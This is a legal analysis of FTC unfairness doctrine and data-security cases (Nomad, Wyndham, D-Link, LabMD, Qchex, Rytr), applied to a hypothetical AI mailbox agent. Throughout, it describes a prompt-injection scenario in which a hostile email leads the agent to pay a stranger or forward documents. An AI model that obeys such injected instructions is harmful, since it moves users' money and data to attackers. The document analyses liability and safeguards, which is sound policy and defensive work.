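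Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Nomad would have 30 days from the order's date to set up its programme. It would have to put one employee in charge, assess the risks to consumers' assets every year, and base its safeguards on the volume of assets at risk and the likelihood of a loss. The safeguards would have to include secure development and testing, monitoring for unusual activity, and yearly staff training. An independent assessor approved by the FTC would review the first year and then each two-year period, and could not rely mainly on management's assurances. The chief executive would have to certify compliance every year.

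Nomad must also be able to quickly pause or limit any system that allows "irrevocable actions such as the unrecoverable transfer of funds" if it behaves unexpectedly, until the company can deploy a remedy. If this is technically infeasible, the responsible executive must explain why in a sworn statement to the FTC. This requirement corresponds to the complaint's allegation that Nomad lacked circuit breakers.

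Nomad recovered assets worth about $37.5 million at the time of the attack, and it would also have to return any it had not already returned. The order includes no fine and no compensation for the rest of the users' losses. It would last ten years, whereas the Covington lawyers say FTC policy had long been twenty. Nomad would have to maintain the security programme only while it operates a service for transferring assets, but the ban on false claims about security would still apply if it moved into another business.

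The order does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. The FTC accepted it "subject to final approval", with comments due by 20 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It received 14 comments and does not seem to have announced final approval since. According to Alston & Bird, on 5 June 2026 the FTC approved a modified version of another order it had proposed in December 2025, against the school software company Illuminate Education. Nomad agreed to comply from the day it signed, but penalties can apply only once the order is final.

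### A similar order for an AI vendor

Under a similar FTC order, the deployer in the mailbox example would need stronger safeguards for payments than for summaries, because the Nomad order ties safeguards to the amount at risk. Secure testing would have to include injected emails, and monitoring would have to cover payments across all users. The deployer would also have to choose service providers that can safeguard any financial assets they interact with, and require this by contract. A model provider could object that it only supplies the text the agent acts on and never interacts with anyone's money.

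The requirement to be able to pause the system would fit agents well. Nobody can reliably take back an email or a leaked document, so sending one could count as an irrevocable action, as well as making a payment. Deciding when to end the pause would be difficult. Nomad could fix its code and reopen the bridge, but a deployer that suspended its agent until it had solved prompt injection might never restart it. The order's option to "limit" the system would be more practical, because the agent could keep reading mail and preparing payments while the user approved each payment to a new account.

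A deployer that runs the agent on its own servers could hardly swear that such a pause was technically infeasible. A provider that released its model for anyone to download might be able to, because it cannot switch off other people's copies. But it would still be responsible for any agent it ran itself.

The outside assessor would find some safeguards easier to judge than others. To check a payment cap, the assessor can try to exceed it and see whether it holds. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to judge, because a model that resists every injection in the assessor's tests may still follow one that an attacker words differently. A good result on those tests would therefore not show that the agent was safe.

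Nomad's order also leaves "secure software development and testing practices" undefined. A vendor fighting a similar order in court could argue that it is too vague to enforce, as the medical laboratory LabMD successfully did in 2018. The pause requirement is less open to that objection because it specifies something the system must be able to do.

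## Wyndham, D-Link and LabMD: what courts require of the FTC

BJ's, HTC and Nomad settled, so no judge decided whether their security was unfair. Three other companies fought the FTC in court. Wyndham, a hotel group, lost its appeal in 2015. D-Link, which sells routers and cameras, persuaded a judge to dismiss the unfairness charge against it in 2017. LabMD, a medical laboratory, got an FTC order cancelled in 2018. None of these courts decided whether the company's security was unfair, but they answered many of the objections an AI vendor would raise.

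### Three break-ins at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. It managed the computer systems that held their guests' card details and connected those systems to its own network in Phoenix, Arizona. Hackers got into that network three times, according to Judge Ambro's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). In April 2008 they broke into one Phoenix hotel's system and guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator's account. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts.

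The hackers returned in March 2009, and Wyndham noticed only two months later, when guests complained about fraudulent charges. It then found malicious software from the first attack on the computers of more than thirty hotels. The hackers attacked a third time late that year, and Wyndham learned of the theft from a credit card company. The hackers obtained card data on more than 619,000 people in all, and the fraud came to at least $10.6 million.

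The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging both unfairness and deception. It said the company had let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had put no firewalls between the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet. At least one hotel used software from a company called Micros, with "micros" as both the user name and the password.

Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the unfairness claim before trial. At that stage judges assume the allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a violation. The district court and then the Third Circuit, the federal court of appeals for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let the claim proceed. Wyndham settled in December 2015.

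Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. Ambro could think of no authority for this. In negligence law, a third party's crime does not excuse a company if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. Ambro replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune if 619,000 customers fell on its peels.

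This argument would not help an AI vendor either. In the mailbox example, the reason for checking payments to new accounts is that a stranger might send a hostile email. A vendor that left out the check could not defend itself by blaming the thief. It would have to show that the check was not worth its cost or that the theft was unforeseeable, which is hard when the attack is so well known.

The vendor might have a better defense if it had warned its users about prompt injection. The FTC argued that guests could not have avoided the harm because Wyndham's privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices". Wyndham did not contest this, and the court found it plausible. The court left open whether guests could have avoided the harm if Wyndham had promised nothing, so a vendor that warned its users could still argue that they had been able to avoid the harm.

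Wyndham also argued that Congress would not have passed specific laws on credit reports, banks and children's websites if the FTC could already police data security under Section 5. Ambro disagreed, because those laws did things that Section 5 did not, such as requiring the FTC to issue rules. He gave no weight to cybersecurity bills that Congress had considered but not passed. An AI vendor could make the same argument about a future law on agents, but it would need to show that the new law conflicted with Section 5, not merely overlapped with it.

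### How much warning a company is owed

Constitutional due process forbids the government to punish people under a law that gives no fair notice of what it prohibits. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures they needed. The company claimed a right to know the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty", a demanding standard that courts apply when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law.

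Wyndham had undermined this claim itself by telling the courts, seven times by Ambro's count, that no FTC rule or decision on cybersecurity deserved deference. If none did, judges would have to interpret Section 5 themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. Under a civil law that regulates business, a company lacks such notice only if the law is so vague that it sets no standard at all.

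In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A court hearing an AI vendor's case would therefore probably interpret Section 5 for itself, whatever the vendor argued, and the vendor would be entitled only to the lower level of notice.

The Third Circuit found that the three conditions in 15 U.S.C. 45(n) gave Wyndham enough notice because they describe a cost-benefit analysis. A company must consider how likely its customers are to suffer harm they cannot reasonably avoid, how large that harm would be, and what better security would cost. The court accepted that there would be borderline cases, but found notice sufficient if a company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

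Invented figures show how this analysis would apply to the mailbox example. Suppose an agent has a million users, and each year one user in 10,000 loses $900 to hostile emails, for a total loss of $90,000. If asking users to confirm each payment to a new account would stop nine in ten of these thefts, it would save $81,000, or about 8 cents per user. But if each user pays five new accounts a year and takes five seconds to answer each time, the delay costs about 14 cents per user at $20 an hour. On these figures, the vendor may omit the confirmation step. If the thefts were ten times as common, the step would save 81 cents per user, and omitting it would fail the test.

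A vendor can do this calculation only if it knows how often attacks succeed, and it is the party best placed to find out. This makes the lack of monitoring that the FTC alleged against Nomad more serious, since a vendor that never measured its losses could hardly complain that it could not judge what the law required.

Wyndham's argument that it lacked fair notice was especially weak on the facts. The FTC had accused the company of using no firewall at critical points and no encryption for certain files, rather than of using weak versions of either. Ambro wrote that the second break-in should have made the risk of losing in court "painfully clear" to the company.

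An AI vendor with no limit on payments to strangers would be in a similar position, particularly after a first theft. A vendor that had trained its model to resist injection, filtered incoming mail and capped payments, but still lost money to a clever attack, would have a much better argument that its case was borderline.

The court also considered a 2007 FTC guidebook that had advised businesses against many of the practices alleged. Published guidance on prompt injection could serve the same purpose. The court looked at earlier complaints as well, comparing the allegations against Wyndham with those the FTC had made in 2006 against CardSystems, a card processor. It found a close match for every item in the older complaint.

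In such a comparison for an AI vendor, poor testing, missing monitoring and the lack of a way to stop payments could be matched with the complaint against Nomad. No earlier FTC complaint alleges that a model followed injected text. A vendor would therefore have clear notice about the safeguards around its model, but much less about how well the model itself must resist injected text.

### D-Link and the flaw without victims

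D-Link had advertised its routers and internet-connected cameras as secure. In January 2017 the FTC alleged that the devices had unchangeable passwords written into their software and flaws that let outsiders run commands on them. It also alleged that D-Link had failed to keep secret a private key it used to verify software updates. According to Perkins Coie's *4 Takeaways From FTC v. D-Link Systems* (2017), this was the first connected-device security case the agency had to litigate.

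That September, Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California rejected D-Link's broad objections in *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.* He agreed with the Third Circuit that Section 5 covers data security, and he held that the FTC did not have to issue rules before bringing cases. An agency may develop the law case by case, and he thought it impractical to insist on rules first in a field that was changing so quickly, reasoning that applies at least as well to AI agents.

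He nonetheless dismissed the unfairness count, because the FTC had not identified anyone who had lost money or whose data or camera an intruder had accessed. It had alleged only that attackers could easily find and exploit the devices, which in his view showed "a mere possibility of injury at best". The flaws had existed since 2011 and the FTC said it had investigated thoroughly, yet it could not point to a single incident. He reasoned that it was just as possible that the devices were unlikely to cause substantial harm.

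The FTC had brought a similar charge based on risk against HTC, which settled. Donato's order shows that HTC could have won a dismissal if it had fought. But he did not hold that the FTC must always identify a victim. The statute covers a practice that "is likely to cause" substantial injury, and the Third Circuit had noted in *Wyndham* that conduct can be unfair before anyone suffers harm. Donato dismissed the count because the FTC alleged no facts showing that harm was likely, and he allowed it to amend its complaint.

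How likely the harm must be is also disputed. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, the Commission said that a small chance of harm can be enough if the harm would be severe. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal court of appeals for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, doubted this later that year in a preliminary ruling that suspended the order against LabMD during the appeal. WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* quotes the court as refusing to read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood". If other courts follow that ruling, the FTC would struggle to prove unfairness when an agent very rarely goes wrong but can empty a user's savings when it does.

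In the mailbox example the user has lost $900, so the FTC would not face the problem it had in D-Link. It would face that problem if a researcher had shown that the agent would pay a stranger but no thief had yet tried. The chance that a user loses money depends on how often attackers target users like her, how often the agent follows the attackers' instructions, and how often the payment then goes through. A researcher's test usually measures only how often the agent follows the instructions. An agent that failed half of such tests might still cause little harm if nobody was sending hostile emails.

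The FTC would therefore need evidence of what attackers actually do. The survey of hidden injections in real CVs provides such evidence for recruitment software, but not for payments. Evidence of thefts from users of a competing agent would help more, as would the vendor's own records of blocked attacks, which the FTC could demand during its investigation.

A vendor would reply that its agent, like D-Link's devices, had been on sale for some time without a known loss. That reply would be more convincing if the vendor had been looking for losses. A missing payment soon shows up on a bank statement, but a user may never find out that her agent has forwarded her documents to a stranger.

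The FTC fixed the same defect in its complaint against Kochava, a company that sold location data from people's phones. A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the first version in 2023 because it did not adequately allege that the sales were likely to injure anyone. The agency added detail about how buyers could use the data to identify and harm people, and in February 2024 the judge let the case proceed.

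Donato also suggested that the FTC might have shown injury another way if it had tied its unfairness count to D-Link's advertising, which it chose not to do. Someone who buys a device that is not reasonably secure has arguably paid for something she did not get. He thought this would "likely be in the ballpark" of substantial injury, especially when added up over many buyers.

The same theory could apply to subscribers who paid for an agent advertised as safe, even if nothing had been stolen from them. It would be weaker if the agent were free or came with honest warnings. The FTC would also have little reason to use this theory if it already had a good deception claim. Three of its five deception counts against D-Link survived, and the company settled in 2019 without any ruling that its practices were unfair.

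### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. The manager's documents folder was open to everyone on LimeWire's network, and from July 2007 to May 2008 it held a 1,718-page file on 9,300 people. The file included Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes.

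The FTC got this file through Tiversa, a data security company, as *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018) explains. Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that others were searching for the file and that copies were spreading. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

In 2013 the FTC charged LabMD with unfair security practices and listed seven general failures, including poor training and out-of-date software. LabMD contested the charges, and the FTC's administrative law judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved that anyone had suffered or was likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed his decision in 2016. They found that the disclosure of the file was itself an injury to privacy, and that leaving it open to LimeWire's users was likely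 to cause further injury. They ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to set up a security programme.

The Eleventh Circuit vacated that order in June 2018 without deciding whether LabMD's security had been unfair. It objected to the order's central command that LabMD maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Tjoflat wrote that this command required the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" and did not prohibit any particular act.

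He imagined the FTC returning to court to enforce such an order, claiming that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need *x*, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who testifies that it does. The judge cannot use the order to decide which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. Requiring *x* anyway would rewrite the order, and the FTC might return the next year to ask for *y* and then *z*. The court would in effect be running the company on the FTC's behalf. LabMD would risk penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing violation.

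### An order about prompt injection

A court that followed *LabMD* would not enforce an order to take "reasonable measures to prevent prompt injection". Experts disagree about which defences an agent needs, and the order would give a judge no way to choose between them.

Removing the word "reasonable" would make the order clearer but no easier to enforce. If the order told the vendor to prevent prompt injection, one successful attack would violate it. But to hold a company in contempt, the FTC must show that the company was able to comply, and no vendor can yet prevent every attack.

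Tjoflat wrote that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have issued an enforceable order requiring LabMD to eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs. In the mailbox example, an equivalent order would bar the agent from paying an account until the user has approved it. The vendor could comply using ordinary software outside the model, and a judge could check the payment records without hearing from experts on language models.

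An order this precise covers only one kind of harm. An attacker who can no longer get money sent to a new account might have the agent forward the user's tax return instead, and the order would not apply. The FTC could add rules about sending documents to unfamiliar addresses and changing passwords, but they would cover only attacks it already knew about. A general duty to maintain reasonable security covers new attacks, but the Eleventh Circuit would not enforce that kind of duty.

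*LabMD* is only one circuit's decision, but vendors elsewhere can use it. A company may seek review of an FTC order in any circuit where it does business or used the disputed practice, so a vendor that sells its agent nationwide could seek review in the Eleventh Circuit. The FTC can avoid this by suing in a federal district court outside that circuit, though a judge there would also have to make any injunction specific.

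The FTC responded by making its data security orders more specific. Andrew Smith, then head of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, announced the change in January 2020 and gave the LabMD decision as one reason. D-Link's 2019 settlement was already more specific. It required the company to plan for likely threats, test its software for vulnerabilities before release, accept reports from security researchers and provide automatic updates.

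Nomad's proposed order continues in this direction by requiring a means of pausing irrevocable transfers. But it also keeps a general duty to run a security programme, much like the one in LabMD's order. A vendor that refused to settle could still challenge such a duty as LabMD did, which gives vendors some bargaining power over settlement terms.

### Whether injury is enough

Tjoflat also wrote that a practice is unfair only if it both meets the three conditions in 15 U.S.C. 45(n) and violates a well-established legal standard found in a statute, judge-made common law, or the Constitution. This requirement could matter more to AI vendors than his rejection of the order. The FTC had not named such a standard in its decision against LabMD, so Tjoflat inferred that it was relying on the common law of negligence and assumed for the sake of argument that this was sufficient.

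This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 policy statement, in which the commissioners said that unjustified consumer injury can be enough by itself. The statute also lets the FTC consider public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair. Tjoflat called that provision ambiguous and did not accept that it lets the FTC sue over injury alone. The Third Circuit had been more cautious in *Wyndham*. It said the three conditions might not be the only requirements, but it was not persuaded by any of the others Wyndham proposed.

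Lawyers disagree about how much Tjoflat's remark decided. Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018), written by LabMD's own counsel, treats the decision as a limit on what the FTC may call unfair. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* reads it more narrowly, as leaving the limits of the agency's authority unresolved. The narrower reading fits the opinion better, because the court assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair and would have cancelled the order regardless.

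If a court adopted the requirement, the FTC would probably turn to negligence in a prompt injection case. It would argue that the vendor owed its users reasonable care, that a careful vendor would have checked payments to new accounts, and that the missing check let the theft happen. The vendor could reply that negligence law often gives no compensation for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. It could also blame the user for connecting her account. The FTC could still win, but the case would be harder than one based on the three conditions alone.

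### Whether settlements add up to law

Congress has never passed a comprehensive data protection law, and settlements are vital to regulating the field, as Dishman notes in *Settling Data Protection Law* (2021). Scholars disagree about whether these settlements amount to a body of law that a company can follow.

Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that the FTC's complaints and settlements work in practice like common law. Judges built up much of the common law by deciding one case at a time and staying consistent with earlier decisions. The FTC likewise publishes its complaints and settlements, rarely contradicts itself, and expects other companies to take note. Lawyers study these documents closely and advise their clients accordingly. Joel Winston, who worked at the FTC for over thirty years, told Solove and Hartzog that the agency designs its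 cases "to send a message to others similarly situated" because it can pursue only a small fraction of violators.

They also answer the criticism that "reasonable security" is an empty standard by comparing it to negligence, which began as a general standard and grew more precise as courts applied it. They compile a long list of inadequate practices from the FTC's complaints, including failing to test a product's security, fix known vulnerabilities or detect unauthorized access, and leaving data open to common attacks such as SQL injection. The FTC could argue that prompt injection is now just as common, but the companies it charged over SQL injection had a reliable fix available.

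Critics reply that the FTC alone writes these complaints and nobody tests them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security* objects that more than 50 separate complaints and settlements are not what lawyers normally mean by common law. Because the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation, its rules probably differ from those that courts would have developed. The law professor Justin Hurwitz has also disputed the comparison. Geoffrey Manne and Kristian Stout argue that the FTC borrowed the word "reasonable" from negligence law without the analysis that gives it meaning. The complaints against BJ's and Nomad support their argument, because they stated the unfairness test without working through it.

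Solove and Hartzog concede some of this. They acknowledge that a firm may settle to avoid publicity even when it could have won, and they see a risk that the FTC could press small companies into accepting terms that it then cites to larger ones. They answer that the public can comment on proposed settlements and that commissioners sometimes publish dissents.

Others would change how the FTC works. Rybnicek and Wright, who was then an FTC commissioner, call for formal guidelines in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), though their article is mainly about unfair methods of competition, the part of Section 5 that protects rival businesses. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* recommends that the agency move closer to a true common law approach. Guidelines would help AI vendors sooner than a common law approach would, but those on prompt injection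 would need frequent revision as attacks and defences changed.

In the Third Circuit's decision, Judge Ambro found the FTC's earlier complaints useful because companies can learn from them which practices the commissioners think fail the cost-benefit test. He agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were of little use for that purpose, since they contain no admission of liability and mostly set out what one company must do in future. He also acknowledged that it may have been unfair to expect businesses to read such documents in 2008. A large AI vendor with its own lawyers could hardly make that argument today.

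A vendor can therefore learn from the FTC's complaints that it might be liable, but they do not establish that it is. When the FTC filed its complaint against LabMD, it had been charging companies with unfair data security for eight years, and the failures it listed closely resembled those in earlier settlements. But when LabMD made the FTC present its evidence, the agency's own judge found that it had not proved any likely injury.

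## Qchex and Rytr: when a third party does the wrong

In the mailbox example, the stranger means to steal $900 and the vendor means no harm. The hackers' crimes did not excuse Wyndham, but Wyndham had only failed to keep thieves out, whereas an injected agent itself sends the money to the thief. Two FTC cases support opposite answers on whether a company is responsible for harm that someone else intended. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that Qchex, a website that created and sent checks, had acted unfairly by sending them for fraudsters. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its own settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, after deciding that a company does not break the law merely by selling a tool that customers might use to deceive people.

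### Checks on other people's accounts

Qchex.com let people send checks over the internet from 2000 to 2006. A new user gave a name and an email address, clicked a link in a confirmation email, and entered a bank's routing number and an account number. After that, the user only had to name a payee and an amount. Qchex then made a check that met US banking rules and needed no signature. It emailed the check for the payee to print, or staff at a related company, G7, printed and mailed it.

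For most of those years, Qchex did not verify that the user controlled the bank account. Account numbers are printed on every paper check, so a thief could easily find one and draw on a stranger's account. Judge McKeown's opinion in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), named after the company that ran the site, gives the scale of the fraud. Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts, which had produced nearly 155,000 checks using over 37,350 bank account numbers. Those checks totaled more than $402,750,000, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The thieves probably got much less, because some of the checks may have been genuine or never cashed. The trial judge found too little evidence to say exactly how many were fraudulent.

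People who received the checks also lost money. One woman received a $4,000 Qchex check as a gift arranged by a man she had met online. When she protested that it was too much, he suggested that she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend of his in Nigeria. The check was bad, and she lost the $3,000 and had to pay her bank's fees.

Qchex took precautions. It had a system that could show unusual activity, such as many large checks, but no employee was responsible for watching it regularly. It blocked internet addresses linked to fraud, and many of its checks carried a warning that Qchex could not confirm the account holder's consent. In September 2005 it added a real test of ownership. It deposited between 3 and 20 cents in the user's bank account and asked the user for the exact sum, which only someone with access to the account could see. But the test did not cover emailed checks or existing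 users who sent checks by post, and a user who passed it for one bank account could draw on others. The payment company that made the deposits ended its contract the following spring.

An AI vendor could easily leave similar gaps. If its agent asked the user to confirm bank transfers but not card payments, a thief would inject instructions to make a card payment.

### Why the court held Qchex responsible

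The FTC sued in 2006. Sammartino (2008), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi, Inc*, ruled for the agency without a trial because Qchex produced no evidence that put an important fact in dispute. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld the ruling. *Neovi* is therefore more useful to the FTC than *Wyndham*, where the court decided only that the unfairness claim could proceed. The Ninth Circuit's decision also binds federal trial courts in California, where many AI vendors are based.

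Qchex argued that it had supplied "morally neutral" software and that its users had created the checks. McKeown replied that, by this logic, publishers do not create books, since authors supply the words. The users also needed Qchex's software and G7's staff to create the checks, so by the same logic nobody created them. She added that one violation can have several perpetrators.

McKeown reasoned that Qchex had "created and controlled a system that facilitated fraud" and knew that the fraud rate was high, so the injury was a predictable consequence of how it did business. She held Qchex liable for harm it had caused "through its own deeds", by creating and delivering checks it had not verified. She said she was not holding it liable for aiding and abetting the thieves, and the court took no position on whether Section 5 allows such liability.

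An AI vendor could argue that the stranger wrote the instruction and the agent merely followed it. McKeown's answer would still apply, because the stranger's email could not have moved any money without an agent that the vendor had built to make payments. Arguing that the same stranger might have fooled the user directly would not help the vendor either. Qchex similarly argued that thieves already had its victims' bank details, and McKeown held that a company that helps cause an injury cannot excuse itself by saying that someone else would have caused it.

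One difference favours the AI vendor, which cannot foresee which emails will mislead its agent. Qchex's software handled every set of details the same way, so the company knew what would happen when a thief typed in a stranger's account number. But McKeown did not require Qchex to have known that any particular check was fraudulent, and thefts through injected agents are also predictable in general.

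The Ninth Circuit soon applied *Neovi* to a payment processor in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* (2010). The court wrote that "Carrying out unauthorized transactions was an unfair practice", which describes the mailbox example almost exactly. However, the processor had ignored much clearer signs of trouble than most AI vendors will see. It received reports of fraud immediately, and customers reversed charges at 10 to 20 times the rates that card and bank networks generally permit.

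A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *FTC Busts Check-Issuing Website for Unfair Practices* (2010), criticized *Neovi* for overlooking Section 230, a law that generally protects websites from liability for information their users supply. McKeown did not mention the law, so an AI vendor could still raise it and argue that the harmful words came from the stranger. This defense looks weak for a payment agent, because the FTC would object to the payment, not to any publication of the email.

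### What Qchex knew

Qchex had extensive warning of fraud. According to Sammartino, it received complaints from at least 186 law enforcement agencies and letters or faxes from about 281 consumers, businesses and banks. Roughly 62% of more than 18,000 telephone calls concerned fraud. The victims included Goldman Sachs, the University of Chicago and the FTC itself. Qchex's president testified that he had expected fraudsters to use the site from the beginning.

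McKeown wrote that the FTC does not have to prove actual knowledge of the harm. She used the complaints to show that Qchex had reason to believe thieves were drawing a vast number of checks but kept operating without proper verification. The complaints helped establish that the injury was predictable, which was part of her reasoning on causation.

She did not say whether the number of complaints or the rate of fraud mattered more, since both were high. An AI agent could draw many complaints even with a low rate of fraud. With the invented figures used earlier, a million users and one theft a year for every 10,000 of them, the vendor would hear of up to 100 thefts a year. That rate would be tiny compared with Qchex's, but 100 similar reports would leave no doubt that more thefts were coming. The better reading is that such reports make the injury predictable, while the low rate counts in the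 vendor's favour when a court weighs the losses against the benefits. A vendor facing its first theft would have a stronger argument on both points.

### Injury after a refund

Qchex argued that its victims could have avoided their losses by asking their banks to restore the money. The Ninth Circuit rejected this for reasons Sammartino had given. Some account holders probably never noticed the withdrawals. For those who did, a refund did not undo all of the injury, because they had to spend time and money getting it and could not use the withdrawn money in the meantime. Qchex also made refunds harder to get by giving account holders little information.

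If the bank refunded the user's $900 in the mailbox example, the FTC could still count the hours she spent arguing with the bank and any fees for bills she could not pay while the money was missing. A vendor could improve its position by repaying stolen money within a day and handling the dispute with the bank, the opposite of what Qchex did. Each user's remaining injury would then be small, although the FTC could still add up small injuries across many users.

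The FTC could more easily show in Qchex that victims could not have avoided the injury beforehand, because many of the people whose accounts the thieves used had never heard of the company. The user in the mailbox example, by contrast, chose the agent and connected her own account to it.

The FTC also easily showed that Qchex's benefits did not outweigh the harm. The agency's expert, a law professor, said that large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely. Qchex answered with a short declaration from one of its executives, which the courts dismissed as "uncorroborated and self-serving". An AI vendor would have much better evidence of benefits.

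The final injunction avoided the vagueness that later defeated the FTC's order in *LabMD*. The agency first asked for an order requiring "reasonable verification procedures", and Sammartino objected that she would have to decide what was reasonable, a job for a regulator. The injunction instead named the procedures that Qchex's operators had to follow before creating or delivering a check. They also had to give up $535,358, Neovi's total revenue. The FTC could not get that payment in the same way today, because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the agency had used does not authorize such awards.

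### A tool for writing reviews

Rytr sold a generative AI service that drafted emails, articles, song lyrics and other texts. One of its 43 options, "Testimonial & Review", wrote a review after a subscriber entered a few keywords and chose a tone. When someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it produced a delighted dog owner's account of reduced shedding and a shinier coat.

In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, alleging that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The agency alleged that Rytr's review-generating option had little or no legitimate use and would fill the market with fake reviews, causing shoppers to waste money and honest businesses to lose sales.

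The FTC alleged in two counts that Rytr had supplied its subscribers with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, and that offering the option to generate reviews was itself unfair. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews.

The commissioners approved the Rytr case 3 to 2. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* explains that the FTC usually brings a means and instrumentalities charge alongside evidence that someone deceived consumers, but here it did not allege that anyone had posted a review written by Rytr. When the trade group TechNet objected that the case could expose makers of word processors to liability, the agency replied that it was "narrowly focused" on the facts, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*.

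### The dissents

Ferguson attacked the first count in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He traced the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not. The Court held that Winsted had done wrong by giving the shops the means to commit fraud. The FTC later used the same theory against makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries and organizers of pyramid schemes who supplied false sales material.

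Ferguson argued that Rytr had made no false statement and that its tool had honest uses. If the possibility of misuse were enough for liability, he reasoned, the makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. He would allow a case over a product with both lawful and unlawful uses only if the seller "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to break the law. In his example, a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company and did nothing after learning that the licensee was using it to deceive buyers.

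In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), which Ferguson joined, Holyoak objected that the FTC's unfairness count assumed subscribers posted the drafts unchanged, without showing that they posted any at all. She also thought the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. For instance, a draft that mentioned shedding might remind a dog owner reviewing a shampoo that it had made shedding worse, which would make the review more informative.

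Holyoak's first objection is hard to answer, since the FTC could have looked for published reviews but alleged none. The dissents are less convincing on whether Rytr knew about the misuse. A subscriber who generates 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month is clearly not describing personal experience, and Rytr's own records showed how many were generated. Even under Ferguson's test, the FTC might have had a case against Rytr for continuing to serve that subscriber if it had found the reviews online.

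### Why the FTC withdrew the settlement

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and he and Meador voted 2 to 0 to set the settlement aside. The White House had told the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners adopted the main arguments of the two dissents. They found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of unlawful use, "or even that the reviews were ever in fact published".

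On unfairness, they wrote that the complaint did not adequately allege "any injury to consumers, much less substantial injury". They also wrote that it failed to weigh the benefits, since consumers gain from new tools "even though almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said in the agency's announcement that the law does not condemn a technology simply because someone could misuse it.

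This order carries limited legal weight because Rytr agreed to it, nobody argued the other side, and no court reviewed it. Later commissioners could take a different view. But an AI vendor under investigation now could quote it to the two commissioners who signed it, and they would have to explain why the vendor's case was different.

They have already drawn that distinction for companies that handle payments. In 2025 the FTC settled for $5 million with Paddle, a payment processor it accused of giving foreign tech-support scams access to the US card system. In September 2026 it settled with another processor, Nuvei, for $4.85 million. The FTC charged Nuvei with unfair practices for serving merchants that it "knew or should have known" were deceiving people, including one scheme that ran more than $30 million through Nuvei. In a statement on the case, Ferguson and Meador (2026) called foreign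 scams against Americans a crisis. The current FTC therefore still holds companies responsible for other people's fraud when the companies had reason to know of it and consumers lost money.

### Where an injected agent fits

Most of the reasons for dropping the Rytr case do not apply to the mailbox example. Rytr wrote drafts, and its subscribers decided whether to post them. An injected agent completes the harmful act itself, as Qchex did when it sent a check. The victim is also the vendor's own customer, who asked for something else. She has lost $900, whereas the FTC could not identify anyone misled by a Rytr review.

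The FTC could charge the vendor for its own practice of letting an agent pay new accounts on unverified instructions. McKeown took the same approach when she held Qchex liable for delivering unverified checks, and she did not rely on aiding and abetting. The FTC would not need to allege that the vendor supplied the means for someone else's wrong. That theory would fit badly, because the vendor supplied the agent to the user, who did nothing unlawful, and the vendor had no dealings with the thief.

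The Rytr order would be a bigger obstacle if researchers had tricked the agent in a test but no user had lost anything. The vendor could then argue that the FTC was again condemning a useful tool because someone might misuse it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Ferguson as repeatedly sceptical of applying consumer protection law to advanced AI before anyone has demonstrated harm, although Ferguson has since said that existing law covers what companies' agents do.

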